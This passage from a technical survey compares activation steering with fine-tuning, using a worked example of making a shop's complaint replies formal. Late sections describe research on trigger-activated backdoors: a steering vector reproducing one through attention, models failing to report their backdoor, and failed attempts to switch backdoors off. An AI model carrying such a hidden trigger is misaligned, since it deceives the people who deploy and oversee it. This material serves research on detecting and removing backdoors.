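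The largest drops in accuracy may not occur when steering only changes the register. Prompting the model to include the concept also lowered accuracy, so part of the loss comes from forcing unrelated material into a calculation. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the prompt and found no significant drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, though that test requires no long calculation.

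Prompt-only steering was also weaker on long prompts in the smaller models. The prompts in these same problems average about 1,000 tokens, and on Gemma-2-2B prompt-only steering had an AxBench score of 0.36, against 0.66 for the full-sequence vector. On Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only steering scored higher, 1.04 to 0.75. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for steering prompts differs from the best one for steering replies, so the shop could not simply move an existing vector from the replies to the prompts.

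### Why a plain vector is not targeted

The steering vector $\alpha d$ is the same for every prompt. Ignoring the final rescaling, adding it after the last layer shifts the logits by $\alpha U d$, where $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The odds of "Dear" against "Hi" then rise by the same factor for a complaint and for a soup recipe. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, its effect on the remaining layers may vary by prompt, but steering does not train those layers to respond more strongly to complaints. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a training step on a complaint changes the model's outputs on other prompts according to a kernel that measures their similarity to the complaint.

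In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found that adding a refusal vector made models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. One model refused to name two countries that use the euro. Restricting the vector to prompt tokens would not prevent this, because harmless requests, such as those for recipes, have prompt tokens too.

### Gates that switch or scale a vector

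A gate makes the strength depend on the current activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,d$$

Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, uses a gate that is either 0 or 1. It needs a second vector, $c$, which they extract from contrasting prompts instead of contrasting replies. For harmful requests they used 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. The gate measures the cosine between $h$ and its projection onto $c$, which works out as

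$$s(h) = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

and switches steering on when $s(h)$ is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$. (The team's software also applies a squashing function to the projection.) An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and the side that best separate the two sets of prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro it chose layer 7 and values below 0.048. The share of harmful prompts refused rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, also found that conditional steering often kept the intended effect while reducing unintended ones.

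According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the CAST software checks the condition only while it processes the prompt. One decision then covers the whole reply. For example, if a customer complains about a late delivery and then asks whether a blender can crush ice, the model answers both parts in a formal tone or both in a breezy one.

DSAS, from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, sets a strength between 0 and 1 for each token at each layer. It distinguishes a source set of texts to change, a target set that shows the wanted behaviour, and a control set to leave alone. A logistic probe (a simple classifier) learns to separate source from control, and its estimated probability is the gate:

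$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is now a list of trained weights. The shop's source set would be complaints with breezy replies, and its control set other messages with breezy replies. Since both sets are breezy, the probe has to rely on whatever distinguishes complaints.

The probe trains on the average activation of each text, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text a complaint, but it then scores single tokens. A word like "cracked" could therefore raise the steering strength in a reply about cracked wheat. At layers where the two sets have similar activations, the probe's output stays near 0.5, so every prompt gets about half the full steering strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping such layers.

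CAST and DSAS both add the whole vector once the gate opens. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further gates for every dimension, meaning each single number in the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot d$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each $m$ is a list of zeros and ones. The first list is fixed in advance and keeps only dimensions whose values clearly separate the two sets of contrast texts. With 700 texts in each set, a dimension is kept if its value is higher in a randomly chosen source text than in a randomly chosen text from the other set more than about 61% of the time, or less than about 39%. The second list changes at every token. The method models each dimension's values in each set as a bell curve and steers the dimension only if its current value fits the unwanted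 set better.

On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of the unsteered model's continuations were toxic. DSAS reduced this to 3.52% and DSAS with GAPS to 0.48%, under the same limit on lost ability. Most of the reduction came from the second list. It also avoids pushing text that is already formal, since it does not push dimensions that look formal.

However, GAPS cannot pick out complaints by itself. In the toxicity experiment, the behaviour to detect was also the behaviour to remove. A reply about soup can be just as breezy as a reply to a complaint, so the shop would still need $g(h)$ to tell the two apart.

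### CLAS

Hsu and colleagues compute the strength directly from the activation. Their method, CLAS, appends a 1 to $h$ and multiplies the result by a trained vector $c$:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h, 1])\,d$$

The last number in $c$ is a constant, and if all the others are zero, CLAS is ordinary steering with a fixed strength. The team first finds $d$ at each layer from labelled prompts. It then trains $c$, starting from zero, with the usual loss on target responses, using only 10 examples per task.

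Take the two-number activations again, with $d = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1, -0.5)$. A complaint at (0.5, 1) gets a strength of

$$0 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

and moves to (1.0, 1). A recipe request at (0.5, 0.5) gets $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and stays where it is. A plain vector with a strength of 0.5 would have moved both to a formality of 1.0. In CLAS, $c$ measures how much a message resembles a complaint and $d$ changes how formal the reply is.

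*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to use separate vectors for detecting a value and steering towards it. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions that detected whether a question involved a value were nearly perpendicular to contrast directions that steered towards it, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09. But detection and steering do not always need different directions. In Hsu and colleagues' tests at a fixed strength, vectors taken from logistic probes steered about as well as differences in means on three of four models, and better on the fourth.

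Varying the strength did not in itself improve style. On a task that called for overly grand vocabulary, a fixed strength scored 81.75 and CLAS scored 77.00. On step-by-step arithmetic, CLAS scored 76.00 and a fixed strength scored 42.00. CLAS also beat LoRA across ten tasks on three of the four models. The grand-vocabulary test steered every prompt, so CLAS could not benefit from leaving some prompts unsteered. The same applies to the comparison in which DSAS did little better than a fixed strength. The shop would have to include recipe requests with their original breezy replies in the training data for training to push $c$ towards zero on those requests.

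CLAS worked fairly well even when $d$ was random. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction averaged 72.4 with CLAS and 32.0 at a fixed strength, while a proper vector with CLAS averaged 86.5. A good score for the trained combination of CLAS and $d$ is therefore weak evidence that $d$ itself represents formality.

### Imitating a prompt

A system prompt also changes a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change by running a model on a reply it had written under an instruction, once with the instruction and once without, and subtracting the activations at each token. The instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas a fixed steering vector shifts the activations equally at all of them. The instruction's effect was consistently larger at sentence markers and at branching points, where the reply could have turned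 towards or away from the instructed behaviour.

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), estimates the strength for each token from its activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,d$$

It trains $w$, $b$ and $d$ together on replies where the instruction worked. One version minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the instruction produces. Another maximises the probability of the reply.

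Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering methods on three character traits, with coherence matched to that of ordinary prompting. On Llama-3.2-3B, a single-layer PSR scored 66.8 for trait expression, compared with 57.4 for a trained vector of fixed strength and 28.9 for a difference-in-means vector. PSR's advantage largely disappeared when the methods acted on all layers, where it scored 92.5 and fixed-strength steering scored 95.8. Later layers seem to redistribute the effect of uniform steering towards the tokens that a prompt would have affected.

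PSR assumes that an instruction acts along one direction at each layer. For some formatting instructions, training barely reduced the difference between the steered and prompted activations, which suggests that a single direction was not enough. Formality may need only one, and the shop could check by looking at the same difference.

### When a gate gets a prompt wrong

The table compares the strengths that five rules give to four messages in the two-number example. The plain vector has a strength of 0.5. The threshold rule applies that strength when the cosine with (0, 1) exceeds 0.8. The probe multiplies it by a logistic function of the complaint score, centred on 0.75 with a slope of 10. The last column uses the CLAS strength but replaces negative values with zero, as PSR does.

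| Message | Activation | Plain | Threshold | Probe | CLAS | CLAS without negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complaint with a question | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recipe request | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Thank-you note | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.4 | 0 |

CLAS makes the reply to the thank-you note less formal than it was before steering, because its steering strength can fall below zero. The threshold gate applies full steering to a mixed message, while the other gates apply half, which could produce a reply that is only partly formal.

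No gate can distinguish two messages that have the same activation, whatever its $c$ or threshold. A very polite complaint, for example, might have the activation (0.5, 0.5), the same as the recipe request. The shop would then have to look for a layer at which the two differ. Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one category of prompt, with refusals for everything else, and found that this worked better when the category was further in meaning from the others. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. Complaints about kettles are close in meaning to questions about them, so the two may be hard to tell apart.

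When complaints are rarer, a larger share of the steered replies go to customers who had not complained. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are complaints, and a gate opens for 90% of them but also for 5% of the other messages. It then steers the replies to 45 complaints and about 48 other messages, so more than half of the steering is misplaced. A stricter threshold would steer fewer of the other replies but leave more complaints with a breezy answer.

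## When a weight update and a steering vector are the same change

Fine-tuning a matrix and adding a steering vector both change the numbers that a layer passes on. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the two changes in one formula. A matrix in the model multiplies its input $h$ by $W$, and in some models it then adds a fixed list of numbers $\beta$, called a bias. If both change, the output is

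$$h_{\text{out}} = (W + \Delta W)\,h + (\beta + \Delta\beta)$$

and it differs from the original output by $\Delta W h + \Delta\beta$. The methods differ in which part of this sum they can supply.

| Method | Added to the output | Numbers trained for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the matrix and its bias | $\Delta W h + \Delta\beta$ | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA at rank $r$ | $BAh$ | $8{,}192\,r$ |
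| Steering vector | $\Delta\beta = \alpha d$ | 4,096 |

Steering adds the same vector whatever $h$ is, so it is a change of bias. The other two methods add something that depends on $h$.

### Rank-one updates

At rank 1, LoRA's matrix $B$ has a single column $b$ and $A$ has a single row $a$, so

$$BAh = b\,(a \cdot h).$$

The update always pushes the output along $b$, with strength $a \cdot h$. If that strength were the same at every token of every prompt, the update would be a plain steering vector.

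In the kitchenware shop example, the first number in each activation is formality and the second is resemblance to a complaint. Let $b = (1, 0)$, so that the update changes only formality. The strength of that change, $a \cdot h$, depends heavily on $a$, as the table shows for three choices of $a$.

| Message | Activation | $a = (1, 0)$ | $a = (0, 0.5)$ | $a = (-1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
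| Complaint with a question | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Recipe request | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Thank-you note | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.4 |

With $a = (1, 0)$, the update adds 0.5 to the formality of each of the four messages, as a plain vector of strength 0.5 would. The two changes still differ, because on a text whose formality is already 1.0, the update adds 1.0 and the vector adds 0.5. Someone who tested only breezy messages would miss this difference.

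With $a = (-1, 1)$, the LoRA strengths for these messages equal the CLAS strengths. CLAS includes a constant of −0.5, and LoRA has no constant. But every message here has a formality of 0.5, so multiplying the formality by −1 gives the same −0.5.

### The Astra edit

The rank-one formula was central to a dispute in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the smaller model's weights, and the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write neural network weights.

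Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out what the edit does. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that loops. From the small model's activations on them it computed a difference in means (looping minus productive), as one would for a steering vector, and scaled it to length 1. Astra then took the last matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19 and changed 64 of its columns in each layer. If $u$ is the looping direction and $w_j$ is a column, the edit is

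$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - 6\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

Subtracting $(u \cdot w_j)\,u$ once would remove the column's component along $u$. Subtracting it six times reverses and enlarges that component, so a component of 1 becomes −5. Every edited column changes along the same $u$, so the change to each matrix is rank one, $\Delta W = u v^\top$. At each token, this change adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ to the matrix's output, where the entries of $v$ are zero for the columns that Astra did not edit.

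In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that Astra did activation steering. The edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, at a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. When they kept the direction and trained the vector that sets the strength, the edit worked better. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects instead that Astra worked on Qwen by writing Python programs, not just by looking at the raw weights.

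Both descriptions of the finished edit are correct, because a copy of the model with the changed weights computes the same thing as a program that adds $(v \cdot h)\,u$ to the original. The disagreement is about how Astra found the edit and how new the method is, and Barry's experiments are more informative about that than the formula. Astra spent about eight hours choosing $v$ by trial and error. Barry instead found $v$ by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for a vector with a strong push on looping tokens, almost none on productive ones, and few non-zero entries. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights instead of 130,188 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. When the direction came from the model's own looping text, which a simple repetition detector had picked out, the score was 47.8%. Most of the gain therefore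 doesn't require a large language model, although Astra's hand-written texts gave a slightly better direction. Wang and colleagues also found short synthetic texts more effective than the small model's real output.

However, Astra's edit differs from a plain steering vector because the strength of its push depends on the text. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that, in the original model, the columns that the edit changes wrote 56% more along $u$ on looping text than on finished text in layer 15, and 42% more in layer 19. The edit scales with that amount, so it pushes harder where the model is looping. Similarly, the shop would want an update that responds to complaints to push harder where there is a complaint.

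### A weight update that acts as a constant

Syed also used gradient descent to train the same small model on its own correct answers to other mathematics problems, changing only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients. This raised MATH-500 accuracy from about 15% to about 43% with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Of the changed weights, 888 were in just four columns in the first three layers.

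Each column multiplies one number in the matrix's input, which Syed calls a channel. These four channels hardly vary from token to token. The steadiest had a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so changing its column by $\Delta$ adds about $-2.688\,\Delta$ to the matrix's output at every token. The model's linear layers have no bias terms, but a constant channel can serve as one, as the formality of 0.5 did in the shop's example.

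To test this, Syed trained the four columns on their own, multiplied each column's change by its channel's mean, and added the resulting three vectors to the unedited model, one per layer. On the same texts, the steered model's most likely token matched the fine-tuned model's at 98.1% of positions, compared with 93.2% for the unedited model. The average KL divergence between next-token probabilities was 0.010 nats per token for the steered and fine-tuned models, and 0.108 for the unedited and fine-tuned models. On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8%, the fine-tuned model 42.7% and the unedited model 11.5%.

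This is about as close as a weight update and a fixed vector have come to matching in a direct test, but the steered model finished its reasoning on 57 of the 96 problems, compared with 69 for the fine-tuned model. Syed also did not test the 510 changed weights outside the four columns, which on their own raised accuracy more than the 888 inside them did. The result shows that gradient descent can produce a steering vector in the form of a weight update, but it does not show that fine-tuning usually does so.

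Syed's explanation is that the training signal pushed the model toward the same shift everywhere, which was to finish sooner. A shop that trained only on complaints would create a similar signal, since every example would push the model toward more formality.

### The feed-forward network

The affine formula covers one matrix at a time. Fine-tuning usually changes several, and the model applies non-linear functions between them. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out what happens in the feed-forward network of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which has three matrices:

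$$F(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h, \quad a_u = W_u h$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function and $\odot$ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose someone steers before the network by adding a small vector $\delta$ to $h$. To first order, meaning that products of two small changes are left out, the output changes by

$$W_d\Big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\delta) \;+\; \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\delta)\Big].$$

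A small fine-tuning update to all three matrices changes it by

$$W_d\Big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) \;+\; \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\Big] \;+\; \Delta W_d\,m.$$

The bracketed terms in the two formulas have the same form, with $W_g\,\delta$ and $W_u\,\delta$ in the steering formula in place of $\Delta W_g\,h$ and $\Delta W_u\,h$ in the weight-update formula. The last term of the weight-update formula, which comes from changing the output matrix $W_d$, has no counterpart in the steering formula. Steering after the network can supply this term because it adds the vector directly to the output.

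Two changes can have the same form without being equal. To be equal, one $\delta$ would have to match the updates to both $W_g$ and $W_u$, and a fixed $\delta$ would have to do so on every prompt. For example, if all three matrices are the number 1 and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, then $F(h) = h^2$ for positive $h$. At $h = 1$, adding 0.1 to the input gives 1.21, and so does raising $W_g$ and $W_u$ by 0.1 each. At $h = 2$, steering gives 4.41 and the weight update gives 4.84. The first-order formula also becomes less accurate as the change grows. At $h = 1$, it gives 1.20 for $\delta = 0.1$, close to the true output of 1.21, but it gives 3 for $\delta = 1$, where the true output is 4.

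Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, after the model has added the feed-forward network's output back to the residual stream. They call this post-block steering. In one fine-tuned Llama model, the feed-forward network's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the whole block's output, and the rest came from attention and the stream itself.

In a model that adds the feed-forward output directly to the residual stream, adding a fixed vector $d$ to that output is the same as adding it to the stream. The choice between them matters when the shift depends on the activation, because a shift computed only from the feed-forward output cannot depend directly on what attention has brought in from earlier in the message.

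### Accuracy of trained steering

Adila and colleagues trained both fine-tuning and steering on six tasks to see how much of fine-tuning's effect steering can recover: three on common-sense reasoning and reading, two on mathematics, and ListOps, which involves long nested operations on lists. Their post-block adapter replaces $h$ with $h + W_2 W_1 h$ at every layer, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ trained at rank 8. This is the DiReFT formula without its constant, and the shift varies with the input. They also tried a version with one fixed vector per layer, which changes only the bias. The name for this kind of training, bias-only adaptation, comes from *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), which applies it with reinforcement learning instead of target responses.

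The table shows each method's average accuracy across the six tasks, in percentage points above or below full fine-tuning.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block adapter | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapter scored within a point of full fine-tuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. It scored higher than LoRA on the two small models but lower on Qwen3-4B. These results may understate ReFT's performance, because the team applied it at every layer, whereas its users normally search for the best layers.

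The fixed vectors did well for their size, about 0.003% of the parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B they trailed full fine-tuning by only 1.7 points on average and slightly beat it on two tasks. They did worst on ListOps with Qwen3-4B, where they trailed by 11.8 points and the input-dependent adapter trailed by 3.1. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same kind of vector trailed by only 1.6 points on ListOps. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors are commonly thought to amplify computations the model already performs. That would fit the vectors doing well on tasks the model can nearly do already, but these results are too uneven to confirm it.

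Adila and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, a task closer to the shop's, using about 52,000 prompts with responses. A judge compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.49% of comparisons, the linear post-block adapter 11.00%, a non-linear version 11.34%, and the better of two LoRA settings 10.52%. The standard errors were about 0.5 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. None of the experiments measured whether the adapters and the fine-tuned models behaved alike on prompts unlike the training data.

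### Training weights and steering together

A layer outputs its input $x$ plus what it computes from that input, $x + F(x)$. Adila and colleagues prove that, as long as $F$ itself stays fixed, updating the output weights and steering after the block can express different functions. The weight update can rescale or redirect $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged. Steering acts on the sum, so it changes both parts together.

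Suppose $x$ is a single number and $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The original layer computes $x + F(x)$, which turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −1. Suppose the task needs $2x + 3F(x)$, which turns 1 into 5 and −1 into −2. Changing the weight on $F$ cannot change the second output, because $F(-1) = 0$. Multiplying the sum would require a factor of 2.5 for the first output and 2 for the second. A fixed vector would have to add 3 to the first and −1 to the second. Combining a weight update that multiplies $F$ by 1.5 with steering that doubles the sum produces both outputs.

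Training a LoRA update and a steering adapter together gained little at first. Early in training, the two learned nearly the same directions, so Adila and colleagues forced the adapter's output to be perpendicular to LoRA's. With this constraint, joint training beat both a rank-8 LoRA alone and a rank-64 adapter alone in six of nine comparisons.

The headline gain of "up to 3.8%" matches a comparison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 88.5 with joint training and 84.7 with rank-8 LoRA. But rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4 there. Across the nine comparisons with rank-16 LoRA, joint training won five, by at most 0.6 points, and tied one. It lost the other three, one of them by 5 points. The proof that the two methods are more expressive together is sound, but a somewhat larger LoRA seems to provide most of the benefit.

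Because the two methods overlap, adding a steering vector only during SFT and removing it afterwards can reduce how much the weights change. In the three-token example, the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.20, and the error on that token is −0.8. If a vector raises the logit of "Dear" by 2 during training, the probability starts at about 0.65 and the error shrinks to −0.35. The loss then pushes the weights towards "Dear" less than half as hard, and the model becomes less formal once the vector is removed.

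So a formality vector would work against the shop, but a vector for something the shop does not want the model to learn could help. If the formal replies promise replacements too often, a vector that already makes such promises likely would leave less of that habit for the weights to learn. The vector would have to match the habit closely, or it would also weaken the training on formality.

### Turning a fine-tuned model into a vector

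Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go in the other direction and extract a steering vector from a finished LoRA update. They multiply the update by a number $s$, so that $s = 0$ is the original model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. For a prompt $x$, the activation at a chosen layer is then a function $h(x, s)$. Its derivative at $s = 0$ shows which way the activation starts to move as the update fades in. The steering vector is the average of that derivative over $M$ prompts:

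$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x_i, 0)$$

Approximating the real update with this vector introduces two errors. The first arises because the activation may follow a curve as $s$ grows, while the vector moves it in a straight line. For a single number in the activation, this error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2$ times the largest second derivative between $0$ and $s$. The second arises because the derivative varies between prompts, and the vector uses the average. Kunda and colleagues show that second derivatives bound both errors, so a steering vector should approximate an update well when those derivatives are small.

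Suppose the shop has fine-tuned its model, and the formality of its activations is $0.5 + 0.6s - 0.1s^2$ on a complaint and $0.5 + 0.2s$ on a recipe request. At $s = 1$, the fine-tuned model reaches 1.0 on the complaint and 0.7 on the recipe request. The derivatives at zero are 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4, so the steering vector moves both messages to 0.9. On the complaint, ignoring curvature raises the result by 0.1 and averaging lowers it by 0.2, so the vector falls 0.1 short. On the recipe request, it overshoots by 0.2. The fine-tuned model had learned to treat the two messages differently, but the averaged vector shifts both by the same amount. Averaging over complaints alone would give a vector of 0.6, which would overshoot on the recipe request by 0.4.

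Kunda and colleagues tested their vectors on three styles: laboured analogies, bullet points, and sophisticated, archaic language. They fine-tuned three models on about 10,000 rewritten conversations per style, extracted vectors at a single layer, and used trained classifiers to measure how often the output showed each style, alone or combined with the others. The vectors averaged 42.6%, or 46.4% when an extra training stage reduced the curvature. The best existing steering method reached 30.3%, and difference-in-means vectors reached 27.4%.

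Most of that lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the improved vectors scored 64.7% and the best competitor 25.4%. The gap was much smaller on Mistral-7B (42.5% against 39.2%) and Gemma-4-E2B (32.0% against 31.3%). Analogies hardly transferred to Gemma, appearing in 0.5% of outputs.

Adding the weight updates themselves together in one model gave much higher scores, 78.2% without the extra training and 79.9% with it. This comparison exaggerates what the conversion loses, because the weight updates acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. The classifiers also detected only the style, so the scores don't measure whether the answers kept their content.

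### Where the equivalence fails

The first-order argument assumes that doubling a small change doubles its effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail badly for large changes. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Still, a shop that tests a formality vector at a strength of 0.5 cannot assume that a strength of 2 will have the same effect, only stronger.

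Ordinary training runs also produce effects that aren't additive. When Syed split the 1,398-weight edit into the parts inside and outside the four steady columns, each part alone let the model finish its reasoning on roughly 60 to 70 of 500 problems. Together they let it finish on about 340. With Astra's edit alone, the model scored 52.1% on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Adding Syed's larger edit of 139,750 weights at full strength lowered the score to 49.7%, but adding it at half strength raised the score to 62.2%.

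The equivalence holds for one layer at a time, given the activation that reaches it, but changing one layer alters the input to every later layer. Syed's three constant vectors worked when each went into its own layer. Packing all three into a single column in the first layer brought accuracy to only about 21%, although the same numbers had entered the residual stream.

Two edits can also behave differently despite similar accuracy at one token limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%, but Astra's used about 22,000 tokens per answer and Syed's about 6,900. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and Syed's 39.5%. Astra's edit made the model reason at length, while Syed's made it stop early.

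The difference may be larger on prompts far from the training data. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* takes the weight change from a small fine-tune that induces a behaviour, subtracts the weight change from one that induces the opposite, and adds the result to the model's weights. In tests on traits such as sycophancy, this often generalised further than activation steering did, which is useful to someone who wants a trait removed everywhere. But the shop wants formality only on complaints, and a weight update and a vector that do equally well on those could still lead to different answers to a question about descaling a kettle.

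## What fine-tuning adds inside the model

A steering vector can replace some weight updates almost exactly and others only poorly. To find out what a real fine-tune does, researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

If this activation difference were the same on every text, the fine-tune would be equivalent to adding a steering vector. The difference could also have a fixed direction but a length that varies with the text, which would suit the kitchenware shop better. In the two-number example, one rank-one update raised formality by 0.5 on a complaint and by 0.05 on a thank-you note. A single direction accounts for all of the update's effect. A constant vector at the average strength over the example's four messages, 0.29, accounts for 76% of it (by squared length). The other 24% comes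 from the variation in strength between messages, which made the effect larger on complaints.

### One direction in a LoRA layer

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on examples that depend on the same unstated fact. In one task, the examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and the test asks which city it is. In another, a code name stands for a function such as $3x + 2$. In a third, the model learns to always pick the risky option (or always the safe one) and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

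The team trained a rank-64 LoRA on one matrix in one layer, so the update could have used up to 64 directions. They recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay along almost the same line in both texts.

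Cosine similarity ignores length, and the absolute value also ignores sign, so this measurement shows that the LoRA's outputs share a direction, but not that they are a constant vector. To test whether a constant vector would work, Wang and colleagues extracted one from the LoRA's outputs, scaled it to their average strength, and added it to the original model. On the hidden function, the extracted vector reproduced much of the LoRA's behaviour when they applied it in early layers, though less reliably and usually with lower accuracy. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or outperformed the LoRA on all three tasks.

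The clearest evidence for one direction comes from training LoRA on a single layer, which is unusual. When the team trained it on every layer, as is more common, the model almost never identified the hidden functions and cities. The direction is also not unique, since five training runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. This makes it doubtful that any one of them can simply be named after a concept.

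### A constant vector that responds to a cue

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. Wang's team trained a constant vector for the task and added it at the last token of every prompt. With the vector, the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the same type, even though the vector makes the same change with or without the trigger.

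Their explanation relies on attention. At the last token, attention computes a query, $W_Q h$, and compares it with a key $k_j$ from each earlier token $j$. The better the match, the more of that token's value vector attention copies to the last token. Adding $d$ to $h$ changes the match with token $j$ by

$$(W_Q\,d) \cdot k_j.$$

The vector $d$ is the same for every prompt, but the keys differ. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each with an attention weight of 0.10, and $d$ raises the trigger token's score by 4. The trigger token's weight then rises to 0.86. If its value vector points towards risky choices, the last token receives more than eight times as much of that vector as before. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the change in the query, so the weights stay at 0.10.

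To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those from the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger no longer had its effect. This is good evidence that the vector works through attention, but it does not show that the trigger's value vector points towards risk, and they call the evidence preliminary. The steered model and the LoRA model both failed the harder part of the task, which was to report that they had a backdoor.

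This means the rule that a plain vector affects all prompts alike may not hold if the shop trains the vector. A difference in means between formal and breezy replies is unlikely to interact with complaint words. But if the shop trained a vector on complaints with formal replies and other messages with breezy ones, gradient descent might find a direction that makes the model attend to words like "cracked" and "refund". Complaints vary in wording, unlike a fixed trigger, so this is less likely to work for a polite complaint with no such word.

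Removing a cue-dependent behaviour with a vector seems harder than creating one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction from a probe that other researchers had used to detect backdoors did no better than random directions, and the team found no single steering intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Directions derived from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor would not normally know its trigger.

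### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, such as a passage about Trafalgar, those shifts may be enough to work out what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six on a guessing game with a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

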